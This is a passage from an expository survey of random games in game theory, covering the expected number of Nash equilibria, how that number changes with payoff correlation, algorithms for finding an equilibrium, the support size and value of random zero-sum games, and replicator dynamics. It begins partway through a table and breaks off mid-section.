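| Average number | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.41 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The average number of equilibria is far below the maximum possible. *Generic 4 x 4 Two Person Games Have At Most 15 Nash Equilibria* (McLennan and Park, 1997) proves the limit in its title, but random four-by-four games have only 2.1 equilibria on average.

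*The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) proves a result for any number of players that includes the two-player formula as a special case. For given supports, the average number of equilibria is the product of two factors. The first is the average number of equilibria that use every action in the game left after removing the unused actions. The second is the chance that such an equilibrium is still an equilibrium when those actions are restored. McLennan draws each player's payoffs uniformly from a sphere, which gives the same equilibria as independent Gaussian payoffs because rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change any best response.

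With three or more players, the first factor is harder to find because an action's expected payoff involves products of the opponents' probabilities. The equal-payoff conditions are then polynomial equations, which may have several solutions. McLennan needed a formula for the average number of solutions of a random polynomial system. *Supplement to The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) works through the formula's proof for a single polynomial in one variable.

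A single polynomial is also all that is needed for symmetric games with p players and two actions, which biologists use to model interactions in groups. Suppose everyone uses action 1 with probability x. Let d_i be the gain from using action 1 instead of action 2 when i of the other p − 1 players use action 1. The two actions are equally good when

Σ_i C(p − 1, i) d_i z^i = 0, with z = x/(1 − x).

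Each positive root z gives an equilibrium in which everyone mixes with the same probability, and there can be up to p − 1 of these equilibria. If the d_i are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the average number is 0.5 for two players and 0.77 for three. For many players it grows like √((p − 1)/2), so a game with 100 players has about seven such equilibria on average, although 99 are possible. The growth is slow because the count includes only equilibria in which everyone plays alike, each described by one number.

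### The growth rate for independent payoffs

For two players, the growth rate follows from the formula for E_k. Apart from factors that don't affect the exponential rate, each player contributes C(N, k) 2^(−k) e^(−kt²/2) Φ(t)^(N−k). By the binomial theorem, the sum of these terms over k is

(Φ(t) + ½ e^(−t²/2))^N.

Each action contributes Φ(t) if it is unused and ½ e^(−t²/2) if it is used. The sum of these two terms is largest at t = √(2/π), or about 0.80, where it equals 1.1512. The term for used actions makes up 0.364 of that 1.1512, so in most equilibria each player uses 31.6 per cent of the available actions. With two players, the average number of equilibria grows like 1.1512^(2N), or e^(0.2816N).

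McLennan and Berg (2005) proved this growth rate in *The asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*. Roberts later found the factor multiplying the exponential, so the average number of equilibria is about 1.75 e^(0.2816N)/√N. At N = 100 this approximation gives 2.978 × 10^11, and the exact formula gives 2.982 × 10^11.

The rate of 0.2816 is the sum of one positive term and two negative terms that offset most of it. The number of ways to choose the supports contributes +1.247 per action. The requirement that all weights be positive contributes −0.438, and the requirement that no unused action be better contributes −0.528. Nearly every pair of supports fails to meet these requirements, but there are so many pairs that the number of equilibria still grows exponentially with the number of actions.

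The typical equilibrium gives each player a much lower payoff than a pure one. If payoffs have variance one, each player gets about 1.78/√N, which is 0.18 at N = 100, compared with about 2.5 in a pure equilibrium of the same game. Mixing over many actions averages good and bad outcomes, and a player whose opponent mixes over 32 actions can't respond well to all of them at once.

### Correlated payoffs: Berg and Weigt's calculation

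The argument above requires the two players' payoffs to be independent. Berg and Weigt had already, in 1999, treated every value of Γ with methods from the physics of disordered systems. Their calculation has four steps.

The calculation uses a single variable for each action, instead of one for its weight and one for its payoff. If the action is used, the variable equals its weight, which is positive. If not, the variable equals the action's payoff minus the equilibrium payoff, which is negative. The equilibrium conditions for both players then become 2N equations. Their left-hand sides are the indicator functions, which are all zero at an equilibrium and nowhere else.

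The number of solutions is an integral over all values of the 2N variables, with delta functions that pick out the points where every indicator function is zero. A determinant corrects for how steeply the functions cross zero, so that each equilibrium counts once.

The third step is to average over the payoffs. The payoffs appear in the integral only as linear terms in exponents, so the Gaussian average can be done exactly. The result depends on the 2N variables only through a few totals, such as the share of actions in use and the average squared weight. Berg and Weigt average the determinant separately, assuming it is effectively uncorrelated with the rest, and report that they got the same answer when they included it in the main average.

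This leaves an integral, over those few totals, of e raised to N times a function. When N is large, nearly all of the integral comes from the point where the function is stationary, called the saddle point. The function's value there is the entropy per action, S(ν), so the average number of equilibria with payoff ν to each player is about e^(N S(ν)). Here ν is √N times the payoff in a game whose payoffs have variance one. Equilibria with the payoff that maximizes S(ν) exponentially outnumber all others, so an equilibrium picked at random almost certainly has that payoff. Both players get the same payoff in these equilibria.

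Solving their equations numerically gives these values:

| Γ | Growth rate per action | Share of actions used | Payoff × √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.190 | 0.36 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.32 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.30 | 2.28 |

At Γ = −1 the growth rate is zero because a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium. The rate rises quickly as Γ increases from −1, then more slowly. At Γ = −0.5, where the players' interests are moderately opposed, the rate is more than half what it is for identical payoffs.

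At Γ = 0, the equations reduce to the bracketed expression in the previous subsection, with the same maximum. McLennan and Berg's proof therefore confirms the physicists' answer at Γ = 0, including their treatment of the determinant. At other values of Γ between −1 and 1, the evidence is numerical.

Roberts proved an exact formula for players with identical payoffs (Γ = 1) drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which gives a growth rate of 0.376 and a support share of 0.293. Extreme values are so common in a Cauchy distribution that it has no finite variance. Berg and Weigt's figures for Gaussian payoffs are 0.362 and 0.295, so the growth rate depends on the payoff distribution, but only slightly even in this extreme case.

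No two-player game without ties can have more than about e^(0.955N) equilibria when N is large. This bound comes from the maximum number of corners that certain polytopes can have. The random games stay well below it even at Γ = 1, where they have about e^(0.362N) equilibria. At N = 50, the bound is about 5 × 10^20, while e^(0.362N) is about 7 × 10^7.

Berg and Weigt checked the growth rates by listing every equilibrium in 100 games with N = 18 for each value of Γ they tested. The agreement was quite good, but 18 actions is far from the large-N limit. For independent payoffs, the exact average at N = 18 is about 66 equilibria, which gives a rate of 0.233 instead of the limiting value of 0.282. Most of the gap comes from the factor of 1/√N in front of the exponential. Games this small are enough to confirm that the count rises with Γ, but not to check the second decimal place of the rate.

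To check the predicted payoffs and support sizes, Berg and Weigt ran the Lemke-Howson algorithm on 200 games with N = 50. The algorithm moves from corner to corner of two polytopes until it reaches an equilibrium. It finds one equilibrium per run, which they took to be typical. An independent game of this size has about 320,000 equilibria on average, and the algorithm doesn't choose among them at random, so the check tests both the theory and whether the algorithm favours unusual equilibria. The results matched the theory well, which suggests that the theory is roughly right and that the algorithm doesn't strongly favour unusual equilibria.

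### Why payoffs rise and supports shrink

As Γ increases, both players get higher payoffs and use fewer actions in the typical equilibrium. According to Berg and Weigt, this happens because an outcome that is good for one player becomes more likely to be good for the other, so both can concentrate on such outcomes.

An observation from one of Roberts's proofs makes the mechanism clearer. If an equilibrium uses every action in the game, each player is indifferent between all of their actions, and remains so if all of that player's payoffs change sign. The same pair of mixed strategies is therefore an equilibrium both when Column's payoffs equal Row's and when they are the negative of Row's. In a two-by-two game, the chance that such an equilibrium exists is 1/3 at both Γ = −1 and Γ = 1, compared with 1/4 for independent payoffs.

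The large difference between zero-sum games and games with identical payoffs must therefore come from the unused actions. In a zero-sum game, a candidate equilibrium that gives Row a high payoff gives Column a low one, so Column can probably gain by switching to an unused action. With identical payoffs, a candidate that gives one player a high payoff gives the other the same, and the unused actions on both sides are likely to be worse. As Γ rises, candidates with high payoffs are more often equilibria. These candidates also tend to have small supports, because mixing over many actions brings the payoff closer to the overall average.

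The best-paying mixed equilibria change character near Γ = −0.59. Below this value, S(ν) falls to zero at some finite payoff, beyond which exponentially many equilibria are no longer expected. Above it, S(ν) stays positive however large ν becomes, so the game has exponentially many equilibria at any fixed ν, although they are an exponentially small fraction of the total and use only a small share of the actions. Berg suggests that these rare equilibria could matter if players can choose among equilibria. The typical equilibrium is what a random pick from the full list would give, and players have no reason to pick at random.

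Exponential growth also depends on how strongly the game discourages players from concentrating on a few actions. In *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*, Galla adds a "co-operation pressure", which makes an action less rewarding the more a population uses it. There is a unique equilibrium when the pressure is strong and exponentially many when it is weak, unless the game is zero-sum. Galla confirmed this by listing the equilibria of sample games.

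### The typical number of equilibria

The rates above are annealed averages. Berg used the replica trick to calculate the quenched average, which describes a typical game.

The calculation uses n equilibria of the same game. Averaging over the shared payoffs links them, so the result depends on how much each pair of equilibria overlaps, measured by multiplying each action's weights in the two and averaging over actions. To extend the formula to n = 0, Berg assumes every pair of different equilibria has the same overlap. This assumption, called replica symmetry, means the equilibria are spread evenly over a region rather than clustered.

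Berg tested the assumption of replica symmetry at Γ = 0 by checking whether small departures from it would grow. They do not grow when ν is above 0.67, a range that includes the typical payoff. At Γ = −1, replica symmetry is on the edge of stability, and Berg only conjectures that it holds for typical equilibria at other values of Γ. If the equilibria cluster at some Γ, the quenched rate there would need correcting.

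The quenched and annealed results differ by at most 3 per cent in the growth rate and 10 per cent in quantities such as the support share, and the change near Γ = −0.59 moves only to −0.58. McLennan and Berg's theorem concerns the average count, so the evidence that a typical game has exponentially many equilibria comes from this replica calculation and from the games that Berg listed in full.

The calculation also gives the distance between equilibria, which grows as Γ rises. At Γ = 1, with weights scaled to average one, the product of an action's weights in two randomly chosen equilibria averages 1.21. It would average 1 if the equilibria were unrelated and about 5 if they were identical. Two equilibria still share more actions than they would if their supports were chosen at random, because some actions are good in many equilibria.

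### Finding one equilibrium

Equilibria are hard to find by guessing, even when there are exponentially many. At N = 50 there are about 10^30 pairs of supports and about 320,000 equilibria on average, so guessing a pair at random finds an equilibrium about once in 4 × 10^24 attempts. Random games are still usually easy to solve, because a few of their equilibria have very small supports.

In *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) use geometry to analyse the method of searching for an equilibrium by trying supports of size one, then size two, and so on. For any two of Row's actions, they represent each of Column's N actions as a point whose coordinates are Column's payoffs against those two. As Row shifts weight from one action to the other, Column's best response moves along the upper-right boundary of these points. Two of Column's actions are both best responses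 to some mixture exactly when a straight edge of this boundary joins them. A pair of Row's actions and a pair of Column's actions therefore support an equilibrium exactly when each pair forms an edge in the picture drawn for the other.

With N = 100 and Gaussian payoffs, Row's pairs of actions give 4,950 such pictures, with about 2.2 edges each. A given edge has a matching edge in the other player's picture with probability about 2.2/4,950. The average number of equilibria in which each player mixes two actions is therefore about 2.2², or 4.9. This average grows only in proportion to log N, so the share of equilibria that are of this kind shrinks toward zero as N grows.

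Bárány and colleagues bound the fluctuations of the count, because an average above one doesn't guarantee that a typical game has such an equilibrium. They prove that the chance of finding none is at most a constant divided by log N for normal payoffs, and a constant divided by (log N)² for uniform ones. The method therefore finds an equilibrium with high probability after trying supports of size one and two, in time proportional to N³ log log N. The guarantee improves slowly, since halving the bound for normal payoffs requires squaring the number of actions.

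Because of this slow improvement, the proof also does not cover the expected running time. When the small supports fail, the best general method is the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which is known to take at most about 2.598^N steps. Multiplying this bound by a failure probability of 1/log N still gives an exponential. To prove that the expected time is polynomial in N, one would have to show that the small supports fail with probability of about 2.598^(−N) or less. Bárány and colleagues left this question open.

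Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time*, study N-by-N games in which every payoff is one with probability r and zero otherwise. They show that looking for pure equilibria is almost always enough if r is at least 0.977/√N or at most 0.385/N. For the larger values of r, which at N = 100 means every r above about 0.1, there is usually a cell where both players get one, and any such cell is an equilibrium. The chance that no such cell exists is (1 − r²)^(N²), which is at most e^(−r²N²) and so at most 2.598^(−N). For the smaller values, there is almost certainly a row in which Column never wins and a column in which Row never wins, and the cell where they cross is an equilibrium.

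Between these ranges, the algorithm looks for cycles. In the simplest case, two of Row's actions and two of Column's form a game of matching pennies, in which each action wins against exactly one of the opponent's two. If both players choose between their two actions with equal probability, each of these actions wins half the time. This mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game if no outside action wins against both of the opponent's two actions, because then no outside action wins more than half the time. Longer cycles work in the same way.

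Collevecchio and colleagues prove that such cycles exist with high enough probability for nearly every rate at which r can shrink as N grows. The proof leaves gaps where r is close to 1/√N and where it is slightly above 1/N. The result concerns the limit of very large games, because the range of r that the proof covers with long cycles is empty until N exceeds roughly 10^59. The question about expected time is still open for continuous payoffs, such as Gaussian ones.

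These results do not mean that equilibria are easy to find in every game. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding one. The problem remains PPAD-complete if every payoff is zero or one, or if an approximate equilibrium is enough. The Lemke-Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some games.

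The results for random games and for the worst case are compatible because hard games are rare in these ensembles. The proof by Bárány and colleagues requires all of a player's payoffs to have the same mean. They point out that with a version for arbitrary means, one could take any game, add a little Gaussian noise to its payoffs, and solve the noisy version to get an approximate equilibrium of the original. Finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete, so a method that worked with small enough noise would make every problem in PPAD easy.

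## Zero-sum games: one solution that leaves half the actions unused

A random zero-sum game (Γ = −1) almost surely has only one equilibrium, whereas random two-player games with independent payoffs have exponentially many. Linear programming finds the zero-sum equilibrium quickly, even when N is large. In that equilibrium, each player leaves about half of the available actions unused.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

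Suppose Row plays the mixed strategy x. If Column knows x, Column will choose the action that leaves Row with the least, so x guarantees Row the smallest of the N sums Σ_i a_ij x_i. To find the best guarantee, Row can solve a linear programme, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints:

maximise v, subject to Σ_i a_ij x_i ≥ v for every j, x_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i x_i = 1.

Column looks for the mixture y that minimizes Row's maximum expected payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this minimum equals the highest expected payoff Row can guarantee. This number is the value of the game, V, and the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

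In equilibrium, Row's average payoff is V, and none of Column's actions would bring it below V. Every action that Column uses must therefore give Row an average of exactly V. As in other games without ties, both players use the same number of actions, k.

Suppose Row had two optimal strategies. Their average would also be optimal, because the constraints are linear. All three would have to use k actions, as many as Column does. The average uses every action that either of the others uses, so the two strategies must use the same k actions. Both would then solve the same linear equations, one for each action Column uses. These equations have only one solution, so the two strategies are the same. *On the Optimal Strategy in a Random Game* (Jonasson, 2004) gives a similar proof. The argument fails for games that aren't zero-sum, because the average of two equilibria is usually not an equilibrium.

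In the three-by-three random zero-sum game from the first section, each player uses two actions and the value is 0.65. Row's unused action would earn −0.13 against Column's mixture, and Column's unused action would give Row 1.84.

### Why half the actions go unused

In *The Value of a Random Game* (1987), Faris and Maier reported simulations in which players with many actions left about half of them unused. For payoffs of variance one, they estimated a standard deviation of about 1.6/N for the value and 0.35√N for the number of unused actions. They later noted in *Confirmation in Experimental Mathematics* that Kuhn and Quandt had reached a similar conjecture about optimal strategies by experiment in 1963.

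Berg and Engel, in *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical Mechanics* (1998), used the replica trick to derive the result that half the actions go unused. They calculated what fraction of all Row's mixed strategies guarantee at least a given payoff. This fraction shrinks as the required payoff rises, and when it reaches the value of the game, only the optimal strategy is left. Berg and Engel assumed replica symmetry, which is easier to justify here than for general games. If two strategies guarantee a given payoff, any mixture of them does too, so the strategies that guarantee it form one connected region and can't split into clusters.

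Their calculation also shows that when the players have equal numbers of actions, an action's weight is distributed like √(2π) max(Z, 0)/N, where Z is a standard normal variable. Half the weights are zero, and the others follow the right-hand half of a bell curve, so small weights are the most common among them. Berg and Engel solved 200 games with N = 200 by linear programming, and both the share of actions used and the value of the game agreed closely with the theory.

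Row leaves an action unused only because it earns less than V against the particular mixture that Column plays. Game theorists call an action dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent plays. Berg and Engel show that the probability that an action is dominated tends to zero in large random games. A mixture of many actions earns close to zero against each of Column's actions, while any single action earns far more than that against some of them, so the mixture does not dominate it.

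Jonasson's proof that the average support is close to N/2 shows why the share is one half. The proof removes one of Row's actions and solves the remaining game. If the action is then returned, Row uses it exactly when it earns more than the reduced game's value against Column's strategy in the reduced game. That strategy doesn't depend on the removed action's payoffs, so the action is equally likely to earn a positive or a negative amount against it. The value is small compared with the spread of these earnings, so the probability that the action is in Row's support is close to 1/2.

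Even though the average is N/2, the share could be far from one half in a typical game. Jonasson proved only that each player uses between 10 and 90 per cent of the actions, with probability tending to one. This holds because any given pair of supports is the one used in the optimal strategies with probability at most 1/2^(N−1), and so few pairs have very small or very large supports that their combined probability tends to zero. Jonasson also proved that the value is typically at most a constant divided by √N, and conjectured that the true scale was 1/N.

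### The size of the value

Romain Cosson and Laurent Massoulié proved in *The value of random zero-sum games* that the value fluctuates on a scale of 1/N for Gaussian payoffs, nearly forty years after Faris and Maier's simulations. The standard deviation is at least 1/N because the value equals the average of all N² payoffs plus the value of the game that remains when that average is subtracted from every payoff. The average has standard deviation 1/N, and for Gaussian payoffs the two parts are independent.

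Cosson and Massoulié used Gordon's inequality to show that the fluctuations are not much larger. The inequality relates the game to a simpler random problem with only 2N normal variables, one for each action of each player, instead of N² payoffs. The solution of the simpler problem is roughly a constant divided by N, times the difference between the length of the vector of one player's positive variables and the length of the vector of the other player's negative variables. Each length is close to √(N/2) and fluctuates by an amount of order one, however large N is. Their difference is therefore of order one, and the solution is of order 1/N.

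Haokun Zhou, writing with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the exact limits in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* and published a formal version of the proofs in Lean, a proof checker. As N grows, the distribution of the number of actions in use approaches a normal distribution with mean N/2 and variance N/8. For payoffs with mean zero and variance one, the value becomes normal with mean zero and standard deviation π/(2N). The two are independent in the limit, so knowing how many actions the players use doesn't help predict which player has the advantage. Faris and Maier's estimates of 0.35 and 1.6 were close to the exact constants in the two standard deviations, 1/√8 ≈ 0.354 and π/2 ≈ 1.571.

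The independence of the value and the number of actions in use comes from two discrepancies, one for each player. A player's discrepancy is the chance that a newly drawn action would go unused, minus the share of that player's existing actions that go unused. Zhou proves that Row's and Column's discrepancies become independent normal variables with equal variances. A higher value makes a new action of Row's more likely to go unused and a new action of Column's less likely to, by nearly equal amounts. The effect of the value therefore cancels in the sum of the discrepancies, which depends only on the number of actions in use. That number cancels in the difference, which depends only on the value. The sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variances are also independent.

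### A game with 100 actions each

The limits give these approximate figures for N = 100 and payoffs of variance one.

| Quantity | Large-N formula | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions each player uses | N/2, standard deviation √(N/8) | 50, give or take 3.5 |
| Value | 0, standard deviation π/(2N) | 0, give or take 0.016 |
| Sum of squared weights | π/N | 0.031 |
| Equally weighted actions with the same sum | N/π | 32 |

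In about 95 per cent of such games, each player uses between 43 and 57 actions. The value is within 0.03 of zero in about 95 per cent, and since the two are nearly independent, both hold in about 90 per cent. The players use some actions much more than others. The most used action is played about 6 per cent of the time, while about eight of the 50 are each played less than half a per cent of the time. The sum of squared probabilities, which measures this concentration, is the same as for a uniform choice among 32 actions.

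How much a player can guarantee depends heavily on the weights it gives its actions. The best single action guarantees Row only about −1.7, because Column can respond with whichever action hurts Row most. Playing all 100 actions equally often guarantees about −0.25. The optimal strategy guarantees the value of the game, which is usually within a few hundredths of zero. Faris and Maier called this improvement over uniform play the advantage of rationality. It matters only against an opponent who exploits mistakes, since two players who both choose uniformly also get close to zero on average. Cosson and Massoulié ask whether a rule simpler than solving the linear programme can guarantee nearly as much as the optimal strategy.

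The number of actions in use varies less than it would if each action were included by an independent coin toss. At N = 100, the standard deviation is 3.5, compared with 5 for coin tosses. Jonasson describes the early simulations as suggesting the binomial distribution that coin tosses would produce, although Faris and Maier's estimate of the standard deviation, 0.35√N, was already well below the binomial value of 0.5√N.

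A simple model accounts for the difference. Row and Column each toss a coin for every action to decide whether it is in the support, and only the cases in which both get the same number of heads are kept, since the supports must be equal in size. The probability of k heads is then proportional to C(N, k)², and the variance of k is N²/(4(2N − 1)), which is close to N/8. The model treats all pairs of equal-sized supports as equally likely, which isn't true of small games. In a two-by-two game, the probability that both players use both actions is 1/3, while each of the four pairs of single actions has probability 1/6. But in large games the model gives the right mean and variance.

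### Which results depend on the payoff distribution

Zhou's limits hold for any fixed payoff distribution that is symmetric about its mean and has a finite variance σ². The game's value fluctuates around that mean with standard deviation πσ/(2N), and the limits for the support and the weights don't change. Ties between payoffs don't matter in the limit, because the probability that a player has more than one optimal strategy shrinks exponentially with N. For continuous symmetric payoffs, the share of actions in use tends to one half even if the variance is infinite.

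The distribution has to stay fixed as the game grows. Zhou gives an example in which each payoff is N or −N with probability 1/(2N²) each, and zero otherwise. The variance is one for every N, but nonzero payoffs are so rare that most rows and columns contain only zeros. A player who chooses an all-zero row or column guarantees zero, so the value is exactly zero with probability at least 1 − 2/N. Even for a fixed distribution with a smooth density and variance one, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Simulations support the figures for N = 100 well when payoffs are Gaussian, but for other distributions, knowing the variance isn't enough to guarantee them.

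The chance that the value exactly equals the mean payoff, which Zhou calls an exact tie, depends on the payoff distribution. It is zero for continuous payoffs. If a fair coin sets each payoff to +1 or −1, a two-by-two game is tied only when it is a game of matching pennies, which happens with probability 1/8. For large N, each added action multiplies the probability of a tie by about 0.729. For another distribution Zhou considers, with four equally likely values, the factor is 0.5625. At N = 100, these factors alone give probabilities of about 10^(−14) for the coin and 10^(−25) for the four-value distribution, even though the value of the game has the same normal limit for both distributions once they are rescaled to the same variance.

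Zhou traces these factors to singular matrices, whose rows satisfy an exact linear relation. Suppose that, after subtracting the mean, the probability that an N-by-N payoff matrix is singular falls like b^N. Then the probability of a tie falls like ((1 + √b)²/4)^N. For coin-flip payoffs b is 1/2, and for the four-value distribution it is 1/4.

Even very weak correlations between payoffs can change the share of actions in use. Berg and Engel consider a correlation of c/N between any two payoffs in the same row. Each row has N payoffs, so this multiplies the variance of the row's average by about 1 + c. When c is positive, some of Row's actions are therefore better than others against most of what Column might do. Row then uses fewer actions, and the game's value to Row is positive on average. If payoffs in the same column have the same correlation too, the value averages zero again, and both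 players use fewer actions than with independent payoffs.

### Unequal numbers of actions

A player with more actions has an advantage. If Row has m actions and Column has n, Cover (1966), in *The Probability that a Random Game is Unfair*, proved that the value is positive with probability

(1/2)^(m+n−1) × Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} C(m + n − 1, k),

for a wide class of payoff distributions centred on zero. This is the chance of getting at most m − 1 heads in m + n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If Column has 100 actions, Row's chance of a positive value is 50 per cent with 100 actions, 76 per cent with 110, 91 per cent with 120 and 99.9 per cent with 150.

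The formula comes from counting regions of space. The value is positive when Row can find positive weights x_i that make all n sums Σ_i a_ij x_i positive, so m + n linear expressions in the weights must be positive at once. Setting each expression to zero gives m + n hyperplanes through the origin of an m-dimensional space. A theorem of Ludwig Schläfli gives the number of regions into which they divide the space, which is twice the sum in Cover's formula. In each region, the expressions have a different pattern of signs. Reversing the signs of all the payoffs in a row or column leaves the ensemble unchanged, so each of the 2^(m+n) patterns is equally likely to appear. The chance that the all-positive pattern appears is therefore the number of regions divided by 2^(m+n).

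A difference of about √N actions can shift the average value by about as much as the value varies between random games. Zhou's formula for this range gives an average value of 0.011 to a player with 110 actions against 100, compared with a standard deviation of 0.016. For larger differences, Berg and Engel's equations apply. They give a value of about −0.066 to a player with 100 actions against 200. Each player uses about 66 actions, which is two-thirds of the smaller set and one-third of the larger. The player with fewer actions uses a larger share of them because more of them can earn a negative value than could earn zero.

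### A population that plays itself

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the two players have the same actions and a_ij = −a_ji. This describes a population playing against itself at Γ = −1. Either player can guarantee zero by using the other's optimal strategy, so the value is always zero.

The distribution of supports is also simpler than in other zero-sum games. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the support always contains an odd number of actions, and that every such set is equally likely, with probability 1/2^(N−1). With three actions, for example, each action has a 1/4 chance of being optimal on its own, and there is a 1/4 chance that the optimal strategy mixes all three, as in rock-paper-scissors.

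The proof tests a candidate set of k actions in two steps. First, the weights must make each of the k actions earn exactly zero against the mixture. When k is odd, a payoff matrix with a_ij = −a_ji is always singular, so these equations have a nonzero solution. As with independent payoffs, all patterns of signs are equally likely, so the solution gives valid weights with probability 1/2^(k−1). Second, each of the other N − k actions must earn less than zero against the mixture, which has probability 1/2 for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/2^(N−1) for every odd k.

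Brandl's result holds whenever the optimal strategy is almost surely unique and the distribution of games stays the same when we reverse the payoffs between any set of actions and the rest, even if the payoffs are dependent or have different distributions. It therefore also covers random tournaments, in which each action beats or loses to each other action with equal probability.

The average support size is again about N/2, but the variance is N/4 instead of N/8, so at N = 100 the standard deviation is 5 instead of 3.5. Both players have the same optimal strategy, so there is only one support to choose, and there are C(N, k) possibilities of size k instead of C(N, k)².

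## Replicator dynamics with random payoffs

Whether players who start away from an equilibrium will reach one depends on how they adjust their strategies, so we can't determine it just by counting the game's equilibria. The replicator equation is a simple rule of adjustment from evolutionary biology.

### The equation for one population and for two

Suppose a single population plays against itself, and let x_i be the share of its members who use action i. Action i earns f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j on average, and the whole population earns f = Σ_i x_i f_i. The replicator equation is

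dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f).

An action's share grows when the action earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. With two populations, whose members meet only members of the other, the equations are

dx_i/dt = x_i (Σ_j a_ij y_j − f_x), dy_j/dt = y_j (Σ_i b_ij x_i − f_y),

where f_x and f_y are the average payoffs of the two populations.

In the two-by-two game from the first section, if half of the Row population uses Top and 60 per cent of the Column population uses Left, Top earns 1.8 and Bottom earns 1.4. Row's average is therefore 1.6, and Top's share grows at the rate 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Left earns 1 and Right earns 1.5, so Column's average is 1.2 and Left's share changes at the rate 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12. After 0.1 units of time, the shares are about 0.51 and 0.588. Top's share keeps growing until it reaches about 0.56, when Left's share has fallen to one half. Both shares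 then fall until all of Row plays Bottom and all of Column plays Right. If 62 per cent of Column had started with Left, the populations would have ended at Top-Left instead.

The replicator equation also describes a way of learning. The ratio of two shares, x_i/x_k, grows at a rate equal to the payoff of action i minus that of action k. If all the shares start equal, x_i therefore stays proportional to the exponential of the total payoff that action i would have earned so far. A player who chooses actions with these probabilities follows the replicator equation and gives old payoffs the same weight as recent ones. If the player gradually forgets old payoffs, the equation gains a term that pulls the player back towards using all actions equally, as in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*.

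Replicator dynamics never introduce an unused action, so a population in which everyone uses the same action never changes, even if that action is a bad one. But if play starts with every action in use and converges to a point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) note in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. At any other point, some action would earn more than the average, and its share would grow whenever play came close.

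### What the dynamics can settle on

A rest point is asymptotically stable if play that starts nearby stays nearby and converges to it. Whether a game has such a point depends on how the players' payoffs are related.

*Statistical mechanics of relative species abundance* points out that when payoffs are identical (a_ij = a_ji in a single population), the average payoff never falls. It rises at a rate equal to twice the variance of the payoffs f_i across the population, so the population stops changing only when everyone earns the same payoff.

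In a zero-sum game, the population usually circles the equilibrium strategy x*. The sum Σ_i x*_i ln x_i is largest when x = x*, and its rate of change equals what x* earns against the population minus what the population earns against itself. The population's average payoff against itself is zero, while x* earns at least zero against any mixture and exactly zero against mixtures of the actions it uses. The sum therefore rises until the actions outside x* have died out, which in a typical large game is about half of them. After that the sum is constant, and the population moves around x* without getting closer, though its shares, averaged over time, tend to x*. The motion can be irregular even in small games. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors.

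With two populations, no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable, whatever the payoffs. The ratio x_i/x_k of two actions' shares in one population grows at a rate that depends only on the other population's shares. If we describe the state by the logarithms of these ratios, the flow preserves volume, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single mixed equilibrium. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) compares these flows with the Hamiltonian systems of classical mechanics, which also preserve volume. The argument still works if we restrict the game to the actions in a mixed equilibrium's support, so only strict pure equilibria can be asymptotically stable.

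Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, analysed two populations with two actions each and independent normal payoffs. If members interact only with the other population, a fully mixed equilibrium exists with probability 1/4. It is never asymptotically stable, because it is either a centre, with closed orbits around it, or a saddle, which almost all trajectories leave. If members also interact within their own population, a fully mixed equilibrium exists with probability 0.216 and is asymptotically stable in a quarter of those cases.

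The counts of pure equilibria therefore show how often two populations have an asymptotically stable resting point. With independent payoffs, about 37 per cent of large games have no pure equilibrium and so no such point. Nearly every large game has none when Γ is negative and many when Γ is positive. Without a stable point, play may approach a cycle, as in a three-by-three game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, or never repeat.

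### Stable mixtures in a single population

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that a small group of mutants can't invade. A strategy p is an ESS if it meets two conditions for every other strategy q. First, q earns no more against p than p earns against itself. Second, if they earn the same against p, then p earns more against q than q earns against itself.

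Together these conditions mean that p earns more than the population's average whenever the population is close to p. The sum Σ_i p_i ln x_i then rises towards its maximum at x = p, so every ESS is asymptotically stable under the one-population replicator equation. Every symmetric game has an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

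Hart, Rinott and Weiss (2008), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies of random games, and the vertices of random polygons*, asked how often an ESS exists when all N² payoffs are independent. A single action i is an ESS if cell (i, i) is a pure equilibrium, which happens with probability 1/N. The probability that at least one action is an ESS is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which tends to 63 per cent as N grows.

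A mixture of two actions i and j is stable if it meets two conditions. First, each action must do better against the other than the other does against itself, so that whichever becomes rarer gains an advantage. Second, no third action may do better against the mixture. The second condition has the same geometry that Bárány and colleagues used to find equilibria. Some mixture of i and j meets it exactly when an edge of the upper-right boundary of the points (a_ki, a_kj) joins the points for k = i and k = j. In half of these cases the first condition fails, because each action does better against itself than the other action does against it. The mixture is then an equilibrium, but a small change in the shares grows until one of the two actions disappears.

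The answer depends on how quickly the chance of very large payoffs falls off:

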